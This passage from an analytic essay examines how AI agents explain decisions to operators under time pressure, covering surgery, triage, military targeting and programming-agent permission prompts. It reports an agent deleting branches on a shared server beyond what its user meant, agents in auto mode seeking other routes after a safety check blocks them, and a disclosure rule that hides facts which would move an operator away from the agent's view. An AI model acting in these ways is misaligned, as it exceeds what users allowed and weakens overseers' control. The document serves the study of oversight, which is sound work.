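If the robot could not read patients' recorded wishes, that would plausibly be a relevant limitation, and the surgeon should know about it. The article could arguably also be read as covering the wishes themselves, because it gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes free and informed consent in medicine, so a court might decide that overseers cannot protect this right without knowing what the patient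 had consented to or refused.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It puts medical devices in a separate group, for AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already covers. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for that group, which would presumably include a surgical robot.

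Data protection law already imposes a duty to explain, but the duty is owed to the person affected by a decision, not to the operator. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

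That last suggestion resembles a necessary reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an example of how such a reason could help someone. A system rejects a university applicant who failed the interview and the essay, had a medium grade average, and scored below 1450 on a test. The failed interview and essay are together sufficient for the rejection, and so are the failed interview, the grades and the test score. A better essay alone would therefore not change the result. The failed interview is in both sufficient reasons, so it is necessary, and passing the interview could reverse the decision.

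Telling applicants or customers that they would have qualified with €200 more income a month gives them something to correct or dispute. An operator usually needs different information. A bank employee given the same explanation learns how the system treats income, but not what a refusal would do to this customer or whether a €10 contract justifies such a strict standard.

The surgeon could not rely on the ruling, because the data are the patient's. The patient might not be able to either, because the right the Court interpreted applies to automated decisions, and a surgeon who genuinely judges whether to repair the damage has made the decision a human one.

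## Completeness against time in a single decision

A robot may have identified everything a reasonable surgeon would want to know and still have to leave some of it out, because the patient is bleeding while the surgeon reads. The standard approach in decision theory is to show a piece of information only if its chance of improving the surgeon's choice justifies the harm caused by the delay.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) works out how to balance complete information against time for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from Houston. If a fault appeared during an engine burn, an engineer had to use a cluttered screen to decide whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to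 ditch in the ocean.

In this method, a computer with all the readings first works out the best action. It then hides some of the readings, works out which action would look best to someone who saw only the rest, and uses the full data to judge how good that action is. The value of showing a reading is how much it improves the engineer's action. The net value is that improvement minus the harm caused by the extra time spent reading it, and can be negative.

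In a simplified form, an agent should include an item if

p × g > c × t

Here p is the chance that the item changes the operator's choice, g is how much better the new choice is, c is the harm done by each second of delay, and t is the number of seconds the item takes to read.

Suppose that each second of delay harms the surgeon's patient by 0.001 units, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. All the numbers in this example are invented. The patient's recorded wish takes 6 seconds to read, has a 0.4 chance of changing the surgeon's choice, and would improve the choice by 0.2 if it did. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the harm from the delay is 0.006, so the explanation should include the wish. A list of the features behind the robot's forecast takes 20 seconds to read, has a 0.05 chance of changing the choice, and would also improve it by 0.2. Its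 expected benefit is 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 of harm from the delay, so the explanation should omit the list.

The result depends heavily on how urgent the decision is:

| Harm per second of delay | Cost of reading the wish (benefit 0.08) | Cost of reading the feature list (benefit 0.01) | What to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.02 | The wish |
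| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | Both |

Harm rarely builds this evenly. A bleeding patient might tolerate the first four minutes well and the fifth badly. Horvitz and Barry allow for this by letting the value of each action depend on when someone takes it. They asked an expert how the risk of an explosion would grow if a burn continued after a propellant failure.

The robot already has the wish on record, so the 0.4 reflects uncertainty about the surgeon, not the patient. In the simplest version of the method, the operator is an expert who would make exactly the same choices as the computer's own model. A more general version uses a model of how this particular operator behaves, including mistakes. To build such models, NASA's trainers started from the expert model and deleted the distinctions that trainees tend to miss.

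An agent that values items one at a time can make serious mistakes. It might leave out both the patient's wish and the forecast, because they are alarming only in combination. Horvitz and Barry acknowledge that finding the best selection generally means searching every combination, and the number of combinations grows from 32 for five items to more than a billion for thirty. One of their shortcuts is to treat related data as a cluster, which suits a conflict of values. The 6 seconds in the example therefore have to cover both the wish and the forecast.

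### Where the 0.2 comes from

To calculate g, the robot needs a figure for how much better it is to respect the patient's wish than to repair the damage, which is the judgment the surgeon has to make. If the robot uses 0.2, it has already made that judgment, without showing the surgeon, in order to decide what the surgeon may read.

Horvitz and Barry got their figures from experts beforehand and built them into the system. This is reasonable for a Shuttle engine, because everyone involved wants the crew in orbit and the engine undamaged. Even there, the designers had to weigh reaching the target speed against damaging the engine. Surgeons, patients and ethicists do not agree to the same extent about when a repair is worse than leaving the damage alone.

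Suppose the designers cared more about survival and decided that repairing the damage was better by 0.3. The wish still has a 0.4 chance of persuading the surgeon not to repair, but the robot now counts that as a change for the worse. The value of showing the wish is 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12, so under the rule the robot should hide it even if reading it took no time. When the agent and the operator might disagree, the rule selects whatever information moves the operator towards the agent's answer. Horvitz and Barry acknowledge this openly in their general version, which values information "from the perspective of the gold-standard model". This kind of guidance helps a trainee flight engineer, but there is no gold standard for the surgeon's decision.

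The cost of delay has a similar problem. If it represents a falling chance of survival, the robot has to decide how bad that is for a patient who would rather not survive in the condition that is forecast. The rule also gives no value to information that leaves the choice unchanged. The legal test of whether a withheld fact would have changed the decision has the same fault.

The rule is still useful if designers limit its use. They could use the reasonable-person standard to decide what the explanation must contain, and use the rule only to order those items and to cut supplementary ones such as the feature list. They could also calculate g under several moral views that reasonable people hold, and use the largest difference in either direction. The wish would then score 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, whichever view favoured the repair. Someone would still have to choose the views, but a hospital could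 inspect that choice before any operation.

### Health professionals under pressure

Van der Waa and colleagues found in 2021 that operators often do not read what the agent shows them, although the rule assumes that they do. In their study, seven health professionals played the doctor in a simulated hospital during a pandemic and sent each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients grew sicker while they waited. The screen showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and marital status.

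Each participant first handled 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent in three ways. In the first design, the agent gave advice and estimated the patient's chance of survival under each kind of care, and the participant decided. In the second, the agent kept the easier patients and passed the morally sensitive ones to the participant, who could overrule the division. In the third, the agent decided everything while the participant watched. The agent offered explanations in all three designs. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

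All three designs used simple agents. In the first, the advice came from ten people without medical expertise who had said what care they would give each patient. In the other two, the agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four characteristics (age, profession, gender and family situation), depending on whom the participant had said should have priority. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward. These characteristics could together outweigh symptoms, which is a strong reason to check the agent's explanation. A severely ill patient who lost points on all four would score 2 and go to the ward, while one with average symptoms who gained on all four would score 3 and qualify for intensive care.

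Few participants regularly read the explanations. Under the first design, they said that extreme time pressure kept them from processing the explanations, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Under the second, two thought that reading an explanation would take too long, and left patients with the agent without checking why it had kept them. Under the third, one said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet afterwards all the participants said the explanations were useful. They rated the usefulness of those in the first design at an average of 3.38 out of 5.

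Skipping the explanations may have been sensible. The participant who counted the missed patients was effectively applying the value-of-information rule in a case where delay left several people worse off. But the rule justifies skipping an explanation only if the operator has good reason to think it would change nothing. Some participants skipped explanations because they trusted the agent, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice was in fact based on the ten non-experts, not on other doctors. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias, which would defeat the purpose of the explanations, since they were meant partly to correct such trust.

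Participants were most likely to ask for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their first opinion. Asking then is a reasonable use of scarce time, but the robot in the surgeon's case has given no opinion that could conflict with the surgeon's.

Seven participants are too few to show how often operators ignore explanations. Everyone saw the designs in the same order, and thinking aloud probably took some of their reading time. The explanations also concerned the agent's advice, decisions and division of the work, and participants might have made more time to read about a patient's own refusal of intensive care. Several wanted the survival estimates back after the second design removed them, which suggests that people under pressure still want facts about the patient.

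### Measuring control in three ways

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, repeated the triage task with 21 people who had no medical background. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when the Netherlands was debating how to ration intensive care if hospitals ran out of beds. Participants had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. They again worked alone first, but this time they then used the three designs in random order. The agents still followed simple scoring rules.

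The researchers measured three kinds of control. Subjective control was how much participants felt in control and how content they were with a sample of the decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that complied with the triage guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience. Moral control was how well the decisions matched the participant's own values, which participants had reported beforehand in a short questionnaire.

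The clearest differences were in normative control. Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when participant and agent divided the patients and lower when the agent only advised. It was lowest when the participant worked alone, though not significantly lower than when everything was left to the agent. The two designs in which people made decisions during the task also saved the most simulated patients. Because participants always worked alone first, practice may explain part of the improvement over that condition, but it cannot easily explain the differences among the three designs.

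According to the abstract, participants "were able to exercise more control" when they received advice or divided the patients. Their compliance with the guidelines supports this, but the design had no significant effect on how much control they reported feeling. One of the rating questions was whether care had ended up well distributed among the patients, and a participant with no control could still have agreed that it had.

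The measure of moral control failed. Average scores were close to zero in every condition, as if people's values had no bearing on their decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the questionnaire, which asked for opinions about age, gender, marital status and profession without putting anyone in a situation that called for thought. But the questionnaire cannot be the whole explanation, because in the third design the agent applied the participant's answers directly and the score was still −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent's decisions depended mostly on symptoms. Even with a better questionnaire, a patient whom the participant favoured would still go home if the illness was mild, and that would count as going against the participant's values.

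Participants may also have departed from the guidelines for good reasons. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that some sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone in worse condition. This would count as a violation because the nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. The experiment could not establish whether participants planned ahead like this.

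Neither triage experiment compared the same design with and without explanations, so they do not show whether explanations improve decisions. Both also predate agents that can write an explanation to fit the seconds available. Such agents could reduce reading time, but people might also trust them more than the crude agents, which the health professionals already trusted too readily.

### AI advice against the clock

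More recent experiments have varied the time available, though mostly for decisions with a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's suggestions. Half of the images had a time limit. The experts abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it increased their reliance on the advice and made the resulting errors larger.

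Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and then answered again. They changed their answers more often after shorter viewing. This was partly sensible, because they had seen the faces only briefly and knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. But when the system was wrong, its answer made participants less accurate at every viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

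People may not notice when they rely more on a machine. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 software developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the steps each developer took and estimated how many the work would have taken without AI. A developer who took 10 steps instead of an estimated 16 would score 0.375, because the tool saved 6 of the 16. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308, yet the two groups reported almost the same mental load. The researchers used the expected effect of time pressure to validate their score, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the effect itself. But it suggests that asking operators how hard they worked is a poor way to find out how much they left to the agent.

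Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier findings conflict, with some studies reporting less reliance on automation when time is short. One possible explanation is that people in a hurry stick with whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first and moved away from wrong predictions more often when they had more time. In the other, they decided for themselves first and accepted the AI's advice more often when they had more time. Hua and colleagues' result fits less well because their participants also answered first, yet changed their answers more under time pressure. A two-second glimpse may leave an opinion too weak to stick with. The surgeon's instinct to repair is a much stronger first opinion, so it may persist despite a late, hurried message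 about the patient's wish.

In their own experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 clinicians decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each of the 12 cases was a spoken report of about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. In some cases, a simulated AI system listed the key facts on a screen as the report went on. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end, which was right three times out of four.

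Clinicians who got both facts and a recommendation had 1.8 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with those who got no help. Facts alone did not significantly improve decisions, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Neither kind of help slowed the clinicians down.

Timing matters more for an agent that explains a moral context. In about half of all decisions, clinicians chose their first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. They later changed only 11% of answers. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. A robot that waits for a complete account may therefore address a surgeon who has already decided. It would do better to announce the conflict at once ("this repair may go against the patient's wishes") and supply the forecast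 a few seconds later.

A longer explanation can also take time without improving the decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation relied on the prediction more than those who saw it alone, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. Their decisions were no more accurate overall, and the most persuasive explanations made them decide much more slowly.

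### Layers and pictures

A layered explanation puts the essentials first and keeps the detail for operators who ask for it. Horvitz and Barry's system for NASA did this with a panel for each group of engines. Each panel grew from a short summary to a full set of readings when the system detected a possible fault in that group. Engineers could also open any of the detail by hand. The panels kept their relative positions so that engineers did not have to search for them.

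In the operating theatre, the top layer might read: "Patient would not want to live needing permanent help to eat and wash (said three years ago). Repair: 70% risk of this. No repair: may die." Most people could read this in about 6 seconds. The patient's full statement and the 40 earlier cases behind the forecast would be a layer below. If the patient were deteriorating at the fastest rate in the table, 6 seconds would be too long. A 3-second version ("Repair likely to breach patient's limit on dependence") would lose 0.06 through delay and gain up to 0.08, though the gain might be smaller because this version omits the date and the exact risk.

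The health professionals in the triage experiment could have asked for more detail but rarely did. Designers should therefore assume that an operator in a hurry will read only the top layer. A layered explanation is risky if the top layer contains what is easiest to state and a lower one contains the patient's refusal. The top layer should at least show that there is important information below it, for instance that the patient expressed doubts about the limit last month.

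Layers let different people take in different amounts of an explanation. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians thought that simple decisions such as allocating a bed needed less explanation than a difficult diagnosis, and some thought that junior staff needed more than senior staff. Seniority is a reasonable guide to how much someone needs to hear about medicine or the robot's forecasting method, but the robot can't infer from it whether the surgeon knows this patient's wishes. In the survey *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, clinicians valued understanding the AI's reasoning less in an emergency case than in two other cases, but still rated it highly.

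Several professionals in the triage experiment asked for pictures instead of text. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, have since tested four formats on 22 doctors who diagnosed lung disease with an AI system's help. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but the doctors were right in more than 95% of cases, which left little room for improvement. They took longest with flowcharts, needed the least mental effort with decision trees, and most trusted and preferred text with the key evidence highlighted.

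The choice of format could therefore save time without improving decisions. A bar can show a forecast, such as a 70% risk, at a glance, but a patient's reasons for refusing a certain kind of life need words, and an icon for "refusal" would hide distinctions that the surgeon's judgement might depend on. Highlighting seems the safest compromise, because it keeps the patient's words and shows a hurried reader where to look.

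### Telling people beforehand

Reading for a few more minutes before the operation does the patient no harm, and it shortens the message the surgeon needs if a complication occurs. If only one operation in fifty leads to such a complication, the expected benefit of reading about the wish in advance falls from 0.08 to 0.0016, but the harm from delay falls to zero. The surgeon's preparation time is still limited, so a briefing cannot cover every wish that might matter.

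Neither triage experiment compared people who had a briefing with people who did not, so the case for briefings depends mainly on this reasoning. A briefing works best when designers can predict what kind of conflict will arise, even if they can't predict when. It does little to help a surgeon on standby who has never met the patient. A surgeon may also forget part of what they read, and a robot that relies on the briefing could leave out the one fact they need. Repeating the wish at the handover takes only a few words and reduces that risk.

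A more ambitious remedy is to ask people for their values in advance, so that the agent can make some decisions alone or choose what to explain. This could in principle also answer the objection to the 0.2, because the surgeon or the hospital would supply the number. Both triage experiments tried collecting values in advance, with discouraging results. None of the seven professionals felt that answering the questionnaire gave them control over the agent, even when they thought it had followed their answers. In the later experiment, the agent that acted alone on such answers followed the guidelines less often than the teams that included people.

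Van den Bosch and colleagues go too far when they infer that control exercised beforehand contributes little to meaningful human control, because their agents had only the guidelines and a few multiple-choice answers to work with. The researchers suggest that a dialogue, or a method that puts people in vivid situations, would draw out more considered views. A conversation between a doctor and a patient about what makes life worth living is closer to what they suggest. It also brings out the patient's values, whereas the triage questionnaires recorded the operator's.

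Van der Waa and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people might feel more in control of a delayed decision if the agent explained the consequences of their instructions. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a master's thesis by Zhang (2022), tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Explanations helped participants anticipate what would happen next but did not significantly increase their feeling of control. For a surgeon giving instructions the day before, anticipating the outcome may be more valuable than feeling in control. If the robot shows that "never breach the limit" would also rule out a repair with a 5% risk of dependence, the surgeon can ask the patient whether they meant to rule that out.

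### Buying time

Sometimes the agent can make the decision less urgent, which helps more than any rewording of the message could. If the robot can clamp a vessel and slow the bleeding, the harm per second might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. The surgeon then has time for both the wish and the feature list, and perhaps for a call to a relative or a colleague who knows the patient.

Mastrianni and colleagues note that "diagnostic timeouts", in which doctors stop to check their reasoning, may prevent errors but slow people down when time is already scarce. More time also does not improve every judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer rejected more of an AI system's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. The extra time seems to have made them more independent, but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

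The robot also has to check that the pause is morally as well as medically safe. A clamp that cuts off blood to healthy tissue may leave the patient with the disability they wanted to avoid. A temporary repair may be hard to undo, leaving the surgeon with only one option after the pause. Surgeons should decide beforehand which holding measures keep both options open, and the robot should warn them when a measure is about to rule one out.

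The triage experiments had no such measure, because patients grew sicker while the doctor hesitated. When an operator cannot pause and does not answer in time, the robot will either start the repair or leave the damage alone, and whoever programmed that default has made the moral decision. That person had more time than the operator to think about it, and could have asked the patient in advance.

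## When an operator faces hundreds of decisions

A surgeon with one patient can usually spare 6 seconds to read a message about that patient's wishes. But suppose a surgeon is on standby for 20 surgical robots, each of which sends a question every ten minutes. A new question then arrives every 30 seconds. Reading the messages takes only 12 minutes of every hour, but if the surgeon needs another 45 seconds to weigh each one, each hour brings 102 minutes of work. Better wording can't solve this, because the weighing alone would take 90 minutes.

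Delay also does more harm when decisions queue. In a single operation, the seconds spent reading harm one patient at most, but in a queue every other patient with an open question waits too. The rule that weighs the benefit of information against the harm of delay could therefore give the surgeon good reason to read an explanation when there is only one decision to make, but to skip the same explanation in a queue.

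Habit makes things worse, because most of the questions would be routine, such as whether to switch to a different suture. After approving 200 of these, the surgeon reasonably expects the next to be harmless and approves it at a glance. That expectation is usually right, but eventually a message will contain a warning that a repair may breach a patient's limit. By then the surgeon will be approving requests without judging them, despite never having decided to work that way.

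### What a commander has to know

Armies that use software to find targets face the same problem with more lives at stake. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), commanders may attack only military objectives. The protocol's rule of proportionality also forbids them to launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts proportionality as customary law.

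The rule is about what the commander expects. A commander who reasonably believed that a building was empty of civilians does not break it merely because the belief was false, so whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the information the commander had. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and ignorance excuses them only if they have tried to find out.

To apply the rule, a commander needs to know what the building is used for now, who is likely to be in or near it at that hour, what the weapon would do to them, and what destroying the building would achieve. The commander also needs to know whether another weapon, time or target would achieve as much with less harm. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so someone still has to judge with all these facts in hand.

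A commander does not get this knowledge from a record that is right only by chance. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies philosophers' accounts of knowledge to weapons. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if it is true, the soldier believes it, and the belief is justified. Robert Nozick proposed a stricter test, which requires that the soldier would not have believed it if it had been false. A belief based on a database entry that nobody updates fails Nozick's test even while the entry is correct, because the entry would stay the same after the troops had moved out.

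Devitt also describes a drone that usually confirms a target using its own image classifier, a human operator and other intelligence. If its communications fail and it has only its own sensors, it may have to withdraw. An agent that presents targets to a commander should similarly report how many independent sources support each identification and how old their information is.

### Maven and the school in Minab

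Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify possible targets. Senior US officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said the Pentagon relied on the system to find top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Maven also incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helps identify points of interest but does not itself create targets.

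The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

The figure describes the whole system, not the time any one operator had. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target, and officers may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The pace also dropped later. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators' time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly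 small", but he gave no number. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ. Both men could be right, since a person can make a final decision in very little time.

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the news site *Local Call* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target. Sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they do not show how long American reviewers took in 2026.

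On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). A preliminary US assessment described by CBS News found that the United States was "likely" responsible, had not meant to hit a school, and may have relied on outdated intelligence that identified the area as part of a military installation. The change in use was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

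According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information with each other. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg about a cascade of preventable failures, which Torpey says included overreliance on AI.

People still dispute how much the software is to blame. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that Palantir and the Pentagon had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. In the first weeks after the attack, sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus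 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts may be compatible, because a person may have approved a recommendation that the software based on a record other people had failed to update.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. The public therefore does not know what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they looked, or whether anything showed the age of the imagery. Such facts may be hard to establish for other strikes too. When Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, asked about particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether they had involved AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

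If the press accounts are right, carefully weighing civilian harm against military advantage would not have been enough to save the school. A commander who reads "military building" expects few civilian deaths, so the attack looks proportionate. Someone would have had to check whether the entry was still true, which takes time and other information to compare it with. This kind of error can happen without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, but that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up the error.

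The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI seems well suited to checking every old entry against recent images, since a tired reviewer is unlikely to do so for the thousandth target.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Software developers face a similar stream of requests, usually with much less at stake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, and users can still choose that mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

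A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. A reviewer who paid no attention and rejected 3% at random would approve 97%, including nearly all of the dangerous ones. An employer who judged reviewers by how often they said no would therefore prefer the careless one.

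A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who catches it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

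The decline fits the idea that harmless requests get people into the habit of approving, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Real developers may be more careful than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with a product it wanted people to adopt. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. Some may never have read the prompts. Others may have read a line of code without working out what it would do, and a plainer request might help them where a rest would not.

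Users sometimes look more closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so it is easier to judge than a command. But people also reject plans to adjust them or because they prefer another design, so the difference between 39% and 3% does not reflect attention alone.

### What a request can state in a few seconds

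An operator working through a queue first has to decide whether each request deserves more than a glance. The most useful facts for deciding this are what the action would do, who would be affected, and whether anyone could undo it. The invented requests below give these facts for three settings.

| Setting | Effect | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | Deletes 14 old branches (separate lines of work) from the shared server | Six colleagues, two with unfinished work | Only if someone has a copy |
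| Military targeting | Destroys a building listed as a barracks | Anyone inside; a clinic next door | No |
| Surgery | Repairs the damage, with a 70% risk of permanent dependence | The patient, who has refused life in that state | No |

A programming agent's request often contains only the command itself. An expert could work out the command's effect, but probably not which colleagues it would affect. The military request is easy to read, but it is false if the listing is out of date, so it needs a fourth item, such as "use last confirmed nine years ago". The surgical request likewise needs the date of the patient's refusal.

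Programming agents also need to include the instruction they are relying on when they ask for approval. One of Anthropic's agents was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A request for approval that quoted the user's words next to "14 branches from the shared server" would have made the difference easy to see.

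These short requests help an operator sort decisions, but they do not contain enough information to make the hard ones. The surgeon can tell from the table that the repair deserves attention, but must then learn that the patient may die without it. If an agent always supplied the full account, the operator would have too much to read, but supplying only the three facts would encourage the operator to simply approve requests that need judgement.

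### Fewer handovers

The obvious remedy is to ask the operator less often. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project without asking. A separate model checks riskier actions, first with a quick filter that errs towards blocking and then with a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though that sample is too small to give a precise rate.

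Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and that the check sends everything it flags to an operator. It would flag about 40 harmless actions and 17 dangerous ones. Nearly a third of the 57 requests would involve dangerous actions, so the operator would have good reason to read them all. But three dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone reviewing them. A careful reviewer of all 10,000 actions might have caught all 20, while one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have caught about three.

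So the remedy is better than inattentive review but worse than careful review. Anthropic accepts this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its study of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

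The user is also less involved in auto mode than the example assumes. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and it stops to involve the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is convenient in programming but would be alarming in surgery. If a repair conflicted with the patient's wish, a robot might switch to another repair without telling the surgeon, who would never learn that the patient had set a limit.

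Whoever sets the threshold also needs to know in advance what makes a decision serious. Anthropic can list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data or disabling logs, but it is harder to list what makes a decision morally serious. The firefighting formulas showed that a score can rate a grave decision as minor if most people find it easy. A threshold that sent only doubtful targets to a commander would not have sent the school in Minab, unless it counted an old record as a reason for doubt. A rule that did count old records might flag so many targets that the commander would again have too many to review.

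Some researchers would set the threshold by predicting what the user would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share, and trained a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. But they found that people often allow too much or too little, and an accurate prediction would repeat those mistakes. If the training data came from tired users who approved everything, the model would learn to approve everything too.

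If designers leave the old prompts in place, many operators will cut the number of requests themselves, with less thought about which ones they can safely skip. When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

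An operator who hears from an agent once a day has not followed its work in between, so each remaining handover needs a fuller explanation than it would in a steady stream. This is usually worthwhile, because the time saved on routine requests can go toward these explanations.

### Grouped approvals

An agent can combine many requests into one instead of deciding some of them alone. The operator then approves a plan, or a class of actions such as "all edits to these files". This keeps a person involved and gives them a better reason to look. If 1 action in 100 is objectionable, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, so an operator who reads the whole group is far more likely to find something than one who reads a single request.

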